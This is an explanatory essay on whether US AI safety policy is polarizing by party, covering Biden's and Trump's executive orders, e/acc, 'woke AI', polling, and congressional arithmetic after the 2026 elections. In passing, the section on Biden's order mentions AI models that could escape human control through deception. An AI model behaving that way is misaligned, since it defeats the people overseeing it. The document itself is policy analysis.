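# Will AI safety become a left-versus-right issue in the United States?

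## The worry and why partisanship would matter

AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a system or a system helping someone build a mass-casualty weapon. In the United States, much of that policy would have to come from Congress, the president and the state legislatures, all dominated by two parties. From 2024 on, commentators and safety advocates warned that one party might adopt AI safety as its cause while the other made a point of opposing it, roughly as happened with climate change.

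The warning combines three claims, and a person can accept some of them without the rest. The first is that AI safety was not a party issue in 2023 and 2024. It had loud supporters and critics, but neither party had a settled position, and in September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a license. (President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump repealed on returning to office, fits this claim less well.) The second is that AI safety could become a party issue, because issues in recent American politics tend to become one if nobody prevents it. The third is that adequate policy would be much harder to get if that happened. The warning depends most on this third claim, since nobody would need to worry about a party split that did policy no harm.

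The advocates fear partisan sorting, in which supporters of each party come to hold opposite positions on an issue. Few voters work out for themselves what they think about policies such as mandatory testing of AI models. Many will take their view from a party cue, a signal from a party's leaders about which position is their side's. Cues have little effect when few people are paying attention, so much depends on salience, which is how much attention voters and politicians give an issue. Salience is distinct from sorting, because an issue can be at the top of the news for months without dividing the parties.

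Politicians and voters can also divide separately. Members of Congress may vote along party lines on a question their voters broadly agree on. A member who crosses over then risks trouble with party leaders but probably not with voters back home. Once voters have divided by party too, a member who crosses over can lose the next primary. In 2026, safety advocates disagreed among themselves about which group had divided. Some thought the politicians had and the voters hadn't, and others thought nearly the reverse.

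AI safety could become partisan if people confuse it with AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias and discrimination and which Americans often associate with the political left. A conservative who hears "AI safety" and thinks of AI ethics may reject both, including safety work on weapons.

### From expert policymaking to open conflict

Some safety advocates explain how partisan sorting could do damage by borrowing from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose theory addresses why American policy on most subjects barely changes for years and then changes suddenly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the premise that Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time. Everything else goes to subsystems, communities of specialists who get little public attention and adjust policy in small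 steps. When a single interest dominates a subsystem, it has a policy monopoly, which usually depends on a simple and favorable public image. Civilian nuclear power had such an image as long as people connected it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse after opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

An issue that leaves its subsystem enters macropolitics, where Congress as a whole and the president deal with it. There, attention attracts more attention, and modest events can have large effects. Baumgartner and Jones give the example of crime. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

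In the advocates' argument, AI safety would start out in a subsystem, where specialists can treat it as a technical problem, until a disaster, a new moral framing or a social movement pushed it into macropolitics. Party leaders would then have to take positions on it. They would take opposite sides, and voters would follow their party's cues. Hostility to safety measures would become part of belonging to one of the parties. American lawmaking gives a determined minority several chances to stop a bill, so the hostile party could block new rules while out of power and repeal existing ones when it returned. Any legislation needed to address the dangers would either never pass or not last.

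The advocates themselves added the step from macropolitics to party conflict. Baumgartner and Jones's theory concerns attention, which needn't split along party lines. Baumgartner and colleagues also treat a place on the national agenda as necessary for major change, though not sufficient. This is a problem for anyone who would like to keep AI safety off that agenda, because there was very little binding federal law on the subject in 2024, and small additions to it would not amount to much. People who think the danger calls for more legislation have a greater need for public attention, and more to lose if that attention divides people by party.

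Even if AI safety became a partisan issue, it seems unlikely that one party would oppose every safety measure. Guns are about as divided by party as any issue, yet people in both parties widely support barring anyone under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying one. Some AI rules would probably keep that kind of support, perhaps those against helping with nerve agents. Partisanship would therefore do more harm if survival depends on costly and intrusive rules than if a handful of popular ones would be enough.

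### Guns, climate and the ozone layer

Advocates cite gun control as an issue that suddenly became partisan. For most of its first century, the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun owners' group, focused on hunting, conservation and marksmanship. On May 21, 1977, gun-rights activists took over its annual meeting in Cincinnati (*How gun rights radicals took over the NRA*, Illawarra Mercury). Advocates say the debate then shifted from crime prevention to identity, and state laws diverged. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have expanded background checks or let courts take guns from people they judge dangerous.

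The parties divided over guns gradually, not at a single convention. According to the book chapter *The Party-Group Alignment of the NRA and the GOP*, the alliance between the NRA and the Republican Party began in the 1960s, culminated in the 1980 election and deepened over the following decades. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gives more weight to the NRA's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, which it says set the alignment in motion, but it dates the start in earnest to the NRA's endorsement of Ronald Reagan in 1980. Politicians took even longer to divide. When Congress loosened the federal gun law of 1968 in 1986, a Republican senator and a Democratic representative led the effort, according to The Washington Times (2011). If AI followed the same course, people would have years to notice and respond, although AI may develop too quickly to leave that much time.

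The better lesson from guns may be what happened after the NRA allied with the Republican Party. The Brennan Center points out that the NRA no longer had to rely on a mass campaign whenever gun control came up, because it had a position inside the Republican coalition. AI companies and their investors could acquire a similar position in either party, but they lack the NRA's membership. Millions of Americans own guns, and many of them regard gun ownership as part of who they are. Using a chatbot has not so far become much of an identity that people vote to defend.

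Climate change looks closer to AI in several respects. The worst harms lie in the future, the public has to take experts' word for them, and the remedy would impose costs on a rich industry. It also fits easily into a long-running dispute about government and markets. Advocates point out that in the United States, doubt that humans were warming the planet grew while the evidence that they were got stronger. They think people had stopped responding to the evidence and were responding to their party.

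Some people in the AI safety community dispute the comparison with climate change. They point out that climate is a much less partisan issue in most other countries, and that other obstacles have slowed action there more than partisanship has. Others note that the climate problem was more tractable than people had feared, even without much help from governments. Whether that second point applies to AI depends on what safety costs. If making AI safe is cheap, companies may do it on their own, and gridlock in Congress won't matter much. If it is so expensive that no company will bear the cost unless its rivals must, then law is needed and partisan sorting could do great harm. The climate comparison is therefore most useful to people who already expect safety to be hard.

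Protecting the ozone layer avoided becoming a partisan issue. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later the Reagan administration signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals responsible, and in 1988 the Senate approved it by 83 votes to none. Advocates credit clear and immediate evidence, a framing that was both moral and technical, and an industry that helped craft the solution. AI shares one favorable feature with this case, since a small number of companies build the most advanced systems, as a small number made the chemicals. But the chemical manufacturers could sell substitutes, while an AI developer has no harmless substitute for its most capable model, which is also the product it most wants to sell. AI also has no single measurement comparable to the ozone readings. Researchers regularly test models for dangerous behavior, but they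 disagree about what the results mean.

### The votes a single party would lack

The claim that one party can't do much alone can be tested against the elections of November 2026, which gave the Democrats large majorities in both chambers. Altimari and Lesniewski (2026), in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, reported the last Senate result, which gives the Democrats a caucus of 56 from January 2027. In the House, Commander (2026), in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, counted 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans on December 4. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on December 12, both between a Democrat and a Republican, so the Democrats can reach 262 at most.

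If every one of these Democrats supported an AI safety bill and every Republican opposed it, the House would pass it easily. In the Senate, opponents could filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a final vote. Ending debate takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, or 60 in a full chamber, and absences don't lower the number. If the bill passed and the president vetoed it, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber would have to pass it again for it to become law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2015).

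| Hurdle | Votes needed, with everyone present | Democrats | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto, Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto, House | 290 of 435 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

Even after their party's best House result in over thirty years, the Democrats would need a quarter of the Republican senators and about one in six of the Republican representatives to override a veto. Absences would help, because only members who vote count toward the two-thirds, but absences alone would be enough only if 16 Republican senators and more than 40 Republican representatives stayed away. By contrast, 41 senators can keep a bill from a final vote, and 34 can sustain a president's veto.

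There are ways around the filibuster. Budget measures need only a simple majority, but the legal scholar Michael Dorf warns that the Senate's parliamentarian can exclude provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental (Dorf (2026), in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*, has tariffs and war funding in mind). A duty to test AI models would very likely fall on the wrong side of that line. A simple majority could also change the 60-vote rule itself, an idea on which Democrats disagree, as Greene (2026) reports in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*

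The president can still veto bills, and Trump has repeatedly hinted at doing so against the Democratic agenda, according to Lotz (2026) in *The new battle for Congress*. Successful overrides are rare enough that Congress usually has to accommodate the president beforehand, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. A president can also let a bill he dislikes become law. Dorf recalls that Trump allowed a housing bill to become law without his signature in 2026. That bill had support from both parties, which an issue loses when it divides along party lines.

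### Would it help if one party owned the issue?

The main objection to this argument is that parties pass laws on the issues they claim as their own. In the House, majority leaders generally decide which bills reach the floor, and in both chambers committee chairs choose which ones get serious attention. A cause that both parties mildly support but neither champions can wait a long time. A party that has campaigned on AI safety has a reason to spend scarce time on it. Some advocates would go further and ally openly with the left. Even a bill that won't become law might be useful. Dorf argues that Democrats can pass measures they expect Trump to veto, so that voters in 2028 know who stopped them.

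The Senate's 60-vote hurdle may not survive the 2028 election. Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026) quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein, who expects the filibuster to end if the Democrats win the presidency that year. Bernstein thinks a majority in the mid-50s is about the right size for this, since leaders can lose a few of their own members and still change the rules. In that case, a party that had made AI safety its own issue could pass laws on it in 2029 without any votes from the other party.

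But the next majority could repeal the law just as easily, and the next president could decline to enforce it even sooner. Democrats passed large clean-energy tax credits in 2022 with no Republican votes, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended or cut back many of them. Democrats had also passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, with no Republican votes, but it survived a repeal attempt that failed in the Senate in 2017 by 49 votes to 51. Baumgartner and Jones's theory allows for such survival, because institutions that Congress creates during a burst of attention often outlast it.

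It's hard to know which example an AI safety law would resemble. By 2017 millions of people had health insurance they could lose, and they spoke up. A safety law helps people by preventing a disaster, so they can't tell that they benefited, while the companies that bear the cost know exactly who they are. A new testing agency with its own staff and expertise might still become hard to remove, particularly if the companies came to prefer its rules to uncertainty. But under the plan, advocates would also have to wait until 2029 for a law that one more election could undo, and many of them doubt that AI development will leave that much time.

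## The case that AI safety is becoming a left-versus-right issue

People who think AI safety is already becoming partisan point to cues from both parties. A Democratic president made AI developers report their safety tests, and Republican leaders called the policy left-wing and repealed it. The Trump administration then dismissed "AI safety" by name and attacked "woke AI." In 2026 Democrats campaigned against large technology companies. It is much harder to find out whether voters noticed these cues than to document them.

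Before the first of these cues, the parties had been getting closer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports on a survey of elected officials in counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, repeated a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. Local officials aren't a sample of voters, and "regulation" covers far more than safety. Officials of both parties also had similar expectations of the technology. They disagreed mostly about what government should do, as Democrats and Republicans do on most subjects.

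### Biden's order and its repeal

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, dealt partly with AI safety in the strict sense. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a class of powerful general-purpose models that could, for example, escape human control through deception or make it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons. Defense One (2024) reported that developers of such models had to share their safety test results with the government.

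The order also contained a good deal of AI ethics. One of its eight guiding principles committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights," and Biden wrote that AI had already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. Even the definition of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, combined safety and ethics by covering "harmful or discriminatory outputs." A Republican who liked the weapons tests but disliked the equity provisions couldn't vote on them separately, since Congress doesn't vote on executive orders.

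Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it, according to Fortune (2024). The Republican platform included the promise. A party committee adopted the platform on July 8, 2024, and convention delegates approved it a week later (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). The platform called the order "dangerous" and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, without distinguishing the weapons provisions from the civil-rights ones. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in the White House, complained to TIME that Republicans were treating national security safeguards as radical liberal ideas.

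Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. Within days he issued a replacement that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). It also directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI.

Some safety advocates conclude that working with the administration in power was enough to create Republican opposition. In their account, advocates in 2022 and 2023 weren't acting as partisans when they took technical proposals to the people in office, who happened to be Democrats. The Biden administration adopted some of the proposals, and a previously neutral cause became associated with a Democratic president. If this is right, advocates can't keep the issue nonpartisan just by choosing neutral words, because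 voters and politicians respond to who adopted a policy as well as to how its supporters describe it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden's order "quickly politicized this issue" and ended growing momentum in Congress for a bipartisan law. Thierer opposes most AI regulation and would probably have disliked that law too. He may also have overstated the momentum. More than 80 AI bills were before Congress in July 2024, but TIME thought it unlikely that any would pass soon. Advocates who expected nothing from Congress had a decent reason to accept the order, although it only required companies to report dangerous test results and didn't stop them from releasing the models that produced those results.

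Other advocates accept that the order lost them Republican goodwill but doubt the loss is permanent. In their experience, Republicans oppose most things Biden supported, but not very strongly. Republican congressional staff in 2025 were often open to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the administration's position. This fits the theory of party cues well, and it also means that a different cue from the same leader could undo the damage.

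### How accelerationism reached the White House

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible and opposes most attempts to slow or regulate it. It began in May 2022 with a Twitter post by a user called Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible and closely connected with AI safety.

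The founders derive their politics from physics. Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from the idea that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it up faster. In this account, life is one such arrangement, and intelligence is a later one that finds energy more efficiently. Capitalism counts as a form of intelligence too, because markets move resources toward organizations that use them well. The paper argues that regulators work from simple models of a system far too complex to control, and that their rules suppress the variety that lets the system adapt. It concludes that people should leave the market to develop AI and follow the "will of the universe," even if intelligence eventually moves from human bodies into machines.

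One reader replied by imagining a doctor who leaves a cancer patient untreated because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The objection seems right, since the universe's tending toward something doesn't make it good. The argument about regulators is better, and plenty of economists who have never heard of e/acc would accept some version of it. But it relies on people learning from their mistakes, which they can't do if a mistake kills everyone.

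None of this was particularly right-wing. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc followers split roughly evenly between left and right. E/acc's founders described their opponents as "decels," people who want to slow technology down, rather than as the left. They also said they supported work on making AI reliable.

In October 2023, two weeks before Biden's order, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto." Andreessen had already shown sympathy for e/acc, and the manifesto brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. It called impeding AI "a form of murder," according to 404 Media, because AI might prevent deaths. Its list of enemies included "existential risk," the concern of AI safety, along with "tech ethics," "sustainability" and "ESG," the practice of investing by environmental and social criteria. Republicans were already attacking ESG, so a conservative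 reader could easily associate AI safety with it. Andreessen still had access to Democrats, though. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, listened to Andreessen and had invited him to a forum on AI that month.

The break came over the following year. In December 2023 Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz criticized attempts to regulate AI based on the computing power used in training, an approach Biden's order had taken. He promised that their firm would support "like-minded candidates" and oppose those who threatened the industry. In June 2024 Trump held a fundraiser in San Francisco with technology executives and investors, and said that the "tech guys" had given $12 million. Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump in July, the month the Republican Party adopted its platform.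 They had joined what people now call the tech right, a group of investors, founders and officials allied with the Republican Party who want light regulation of AI.

Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, by saying he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. In the speech's best-known line, he said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). This was a clear party cue, because a Republican voter who had never thought about AI safety could learn from it that the vice president thought little of the idea.

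It is less clear how much e/acc influenced the speech. Investors who held similar views joined the Trump coalition, and the administration's policy came to resemble their views. But Republicans had opposed business regulation for decades before e/acc existed. Vance also warned that restrictions would protect established companies from competitors, which is an ordinary free-market argument. And one of the four priorities listed in Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) was to make AI good for workers, which isn't much of an e/acc theme. The investors may have mattered most because they gave money and made hostility to AI safety more prominent among Republicans.

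### "Woke AI" and the confusion of bias with catastrophe

Another of Vance's four priorities was removing ideological bias from AI. People on the right use the label "woke AI" for systems they say are trained to favor progressive views. Mannes's *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?* quotes the example Vance gave in Paris, an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black.

Google's chatbot Gemini began making images of people in February 2024. Within weeks users were sharing pictures of black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024). Gemini also often refused to make pictures of white people. Elon Musk and others called Google "woke," and conservative commentators accused it of bias against white people. Google's Raghavan (2024) acknowledged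 in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the feature had "missed the mark." Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Critics had made the opposite complaint about earlier image generators, which mostly produced pictures of white people when asked for professionals.

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two conditions. The models must be truthful, giving priority to historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. New contracts must include these conditions, and a company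 that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in reasonable time must pay for the removal of its model.

The order's requirements are milder than its title suggests. A company can meet the neutrality condition by disclosing the instructions and specifications that shape its model's answers. The order makes exceptions for national security and doesn't cover private sales. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) objects that "ideological bias" is so vague that developers will have to guess what the president considers woke. That seems a fair worry for anyone who depends on federal contracts. But the order doesn't forbid developers from testing whether a model could help build a weapon, or from training it to refuse such requests.

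The order's reasoning nevertheless mixes the two subjects. One of its examples is an AI model that would not allow a user to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Trump's complaint there is that the model put fairness ahead of preventing a catastrophe. The order also calls diversity policy an "existential threat to reliable AI," using a term that safety advocates normally apply to threats to human survival.

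The confusion also has a technical cause. Developers use much the same methods to reduce bias as to prevent dangerous answers. They train the model to avoid certain outputs and hire testers to find the cases where it fails. Semafor described companies building guardrails both to limit abuse and to avoid bias. To people who know guardrails mainly from a chatbot that refuses to draw a white family, a proposal for stronger guardrails will sound like more of the same, even if they don't object to a model refusing to explain how to make nerve gas.

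Critics have also used the label "woke" against the AI developer Anthropic in disputes that had little to do with bias. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of trying to bring in "woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California. Anthropic had endorsed a new California law that requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. By then "woke" may have meant little more than "on the other side," which is enough for the word to serve as a party cue.

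### Whether the public confuses them

A survey taken during the Gemini controversy suggests that ideology affected Americans' views of bias more than their views of safety. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans between March 1 and 6, 2024, about a week after Google paused the feature, and 1,800 Germans later that month. Both samples came from online panels, with quotas to match the population on traits such as age and sex. Respondents rated how important four qualities were in choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

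The safety question asked about measures to keep AI from producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content," and the bias question asked about efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly. Another asked about AI that promotes positive social values and presents an aspirational view of society, which is close to what critics accused Gemini of doing. The last column below shows how much Americans' ratings changed with each step from liberal to conservative on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for party, age, sex, education, use of AI and support for free speech.

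| Feature | US average | German average | Change per step toward conservative, US (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | −0.05 (−0.10 to −0.01) |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | −0.11 (−0.17 to −0.06) |
| Aspirational goals | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.08) |

The estimates imply that the most conservative Americans rated bias reduction about two-thirds of a point lower than the most liberal. For safety, the difference was about a quarter of a point, and the data are consistent with no difference. The gap between women and men was much larger, with women rating safety 0.69 points higher. Supporting the Democratic Party made no clear difference to either rating once the model included ideology, though party and ideology overlap so much that it's hard to separate their effects.

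This is good news for anyone who hopes to keep safety and bias separate, but the intervals for the two overlap, so the survey doesn't firmly establish that ideology matters more for one than for the other. "Harmful content" is also a very different concern from losing control of an AI system, and choosing a chatbot isn't the same as supporting a law.

In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's separate estimates for each country, ideology made almost no difference to how much Americans cared about aspirational goals, whereas Germans further to the right cared less about them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that Americans are more polarized than Germans on these goals because the effect of ideology differed between the countries, but the estimates point the other way. If the Gemini episode had turned American conservatives in particular against AI with a social mission, the survey should have picked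 up some sign of it.

### Democrats run against Big Tech

By 2026 Democrats were sending cues too. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, searched that year's campaign advertising. Its report *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns used what the group calls tech-accountability messages. The group had found only two ads from 2020 to 2024 in which Democrats or their allies mentioned Big Tech. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts races and the other counts ads, but the increase was plainly large. By some estimates, campaigns spent $60 million on such ads.

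The ads appeared in most of the closest contests, including 86% of the Senate races that forecasters rated toss-ups. In Alaska's toss-up Senate race, Democrat Mary Peltola blamed large technology companies' data centers for rising bills. Other Democrats attacked opponents for taking the industry's money or supporting its tax breaks. A voter who saw enough of these ads would have come away thinking that Republicans were the party of Big Tech and that Democrats would stand up to it. That voter could easily come to see rules for AI companies, including safety rules, as a Democratic cause.

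But the messages were mostly about issues other than AI's dangers. Some of the ads warned about those dangers, though the cost of living and corruption were much more common themes. A candidate can win on electricity prices without having a view on testing AI models. The group searched television and radio captions for phrases such as "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," and looked through Meta's and Google's political ad libraries. An ad warning that AI could help terrorists make a bioweapon might not have turned up unless it also used one of those phrases.

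Republican campaigns used such messages in 28 of the 136 races and Democratic campaigns in 125, a ratio of more than four to one in the Democrats' favor. Because those figures add up to 153, both sides must have used them in about 17 races. When both candidates in a race run against Big Tech, voters can't tell from the ads which party supports it.

### Did the cues change anyone's mind?

Researchers can show that a cue changed opinion only if they ask comparable people the same question before and after it, or show it to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves. Hatz and colleagues asked twice, but both times before Biden's order. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked only once, so they can't tell whether Gemini had changed anyone's opinion. The Tech Oversight Project argues that campaigns test a message carefully before they spend heavily on it. If so, the ads are evidence that many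 voters already distrusted the industry, but it is unknown how many the ads persuaded.

The effects on government are much better documented. Biden's reporting requirement ended, and federal agencies had to review what they had done under it. According to Brookings, the administration also planned to remove references to diversity, misinformation and climate change from federal guidelines on managing AI risks. Party leaders made these changes without needing their voters to change their minds. In late June 2024, eight months after Biden's order, 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats still preferred a careful approach to AI over racing to be first, according to a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

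Those figures don't prove that voters would resist the cues for long. In July 2024 Fortune noted that AI wasn't yet a top concern for voters, and presumably few of them knew what the Republican platform promised about it. Many more people were paying attention to AI by the fall of 2026, but by then Trump's statements about its risks had become harder to follow.

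## The case that the split runs inside both parties, and what polls show

By the fall of 2026, Trump was sending mixed cues about AI, leading Republicans were contradicting one another, and so were leading Democrats. Some observers conclude that AI divides each party internally more than it divides the parties from each other. In their view, both parties include people who want to restrain AI companies and people who want to leave them alone, and a populist Republican may agree more about AI with a populist Democrat than with Trump.

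Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, gives a reason to expect a split inside both parties. Over about six decades, American voters moved into the party that matched their ideology, and education became the best demographic predictor of a voter's party. But this sorting left a populist, often working-class wing among the Democrats and a smaller cosmopolitan wing among the Republicans. AI cuts across party lines because it sets populists in both parties against the industry. For AI safety to become a partisan issue, each party would have to defeat or convert one of its wings.

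### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws on AI. This preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws, mattered for AI safety because the states were the most likely source of binding rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote a version that used federal broadband money to press states to comply. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the whole provision. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

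The count makes senators look more united than they were. Cruz himself voted with the majority once it was clear his side had lost. Nearly every House Republican had voted for the tax and spending bill that contained the moratorium, though the moratorium was a small part of it. Senators also had reasons to oppose the moratorium that had little to do with AI catastrophes, such as protecting children, musicians and the powers of the states. Still, if shielding AI companies from state law had been a settled Republican position in mid-2025, more than one Republican senator would have voted to keep the moratorium.

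In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to achieve much of what the Senate had refused. It directed his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, write that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate. That seems too strong, since a president can't cancel a state law by order, and the result depends on the courts and on how badly each state needs the money. They are more convincing when they argue that the order served a wealthy industry against the wishes of voters in Republican and Democratic states alike, even though Trump's movement presents itself as populist. They also describe progressives and Trump supporters turning out together against local data centers, and they think this opposition could eventually divide Trump's coalition.

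### Republicans against Republicans

The tech right's main opponents within the party are the populist right, Republicans and conservative media figures who are hostile to large technology companies and wary of AI. Both groups could find something they liked in Vance's Paris speech, in which he promised to deregulate, harm American adversaries and help American workers. An essay in UnHerd interprets this mix of promises as a sign that factions with different priorities were competing to shape the administration's policy.

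The disagreement among Republicans was public by September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slower pace. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed. But Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk." Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. And John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, which is AI safety in the strict sense.

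Conservatives outside Congress also disagreed about regulating AI, as they did at a forum covered in *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026). *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reports that the socialist senator and Trump's former strategist are both part of the backlash against AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* says AI is unusual among important issues because politicians, commentators and voters are still making up their minds about it.

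However, right-wing populists who oppose the AI industry can lose conservative support. Amy Kremer, a longtime figure in the conservative Tea Party movement, chairs Humans First, which campaigns for an "America First AI policy" and protests against data centers. Conservative outlets disavowed the group, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), and critics accused it of being a fake grassroots organization aligned with the left. The accusation suggests that some conservatives already regard opposition to the AI industry as left-wing, which weakens the case that the issue cuts across both parties.

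### How far Democrats would go

Basu reports that in September 2026 Democrats agreed AI was urgent but disagreed about what to do. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Former President Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority, and its House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had called a meeting to discuss possible action.

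Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, criticizes Democratic leaders for doing little to turn public anger at the industry into a platform, except partly on data centers. Many Democratic candidates were already running ads against Big Tech, so they seem to have moved faster than the party's leaders.

The industry also has allies among Democrats. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) describes Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its money comes largely from Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The Democratic arm suggests that these donors don't expect the Republican Party to protect them reliably.

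But Republicans were arguing about whether government should slow or regulate AI at all, while most of the prominent Democrats were arguing about how much it should do. The Democrats' disagreement is weaker evidence against partisan sorting, because a party can be divided over how far government should go and still clearly favor a larger role for it than the other party does, as Democrats do in health care.

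### Accelerationists and safetyists

Some people think the important division has little to do with party. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) argues that AI policy is polarizing between "accelerationists," who want faster development, and "safetyists," who want more caution. The accelerationist camp is broader than e/acc and includes people who simply think regulation would help China. The essay argues that each camp forms its views by opposing the other, which makes compromise impossible and narrows what people notice. It says safetyists obsess about their opponents' super PACs, while accelerationists fret about the California safety law that Anthropic endorsed, which the essay describes as fairly harmless and in many ways good.

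If the main split over AI safety runs inside both parties, keeping the issue out of party politics would solve less than its advocates hope. Two hostile camps can block each other's bills even if each includes Republicans and Democrats.

A more basic problem with the argument from factions is that issues often divide parties internally before they divide them from each other. In the 1970s, Democrats and Republicans in Congress were each divided over abortion. Over the next few decades, politicians who disagreed with their party changed their position, retired or lost. The factions of 2026 are good evidence that sorting on AI is incomplete, but they would look much the same whether sorting had stalled or was just beginning.

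### Has Trump settled the Republican position?

A president can end such a quarrel by repeating a clear cue. Basu described Trump in mid-September 2026 as wholly committed to building faster, regulating less and beating China. In Ireland on September 13, Trump blamed the new safety warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported.

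Trump then softened his position. In October he created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation."

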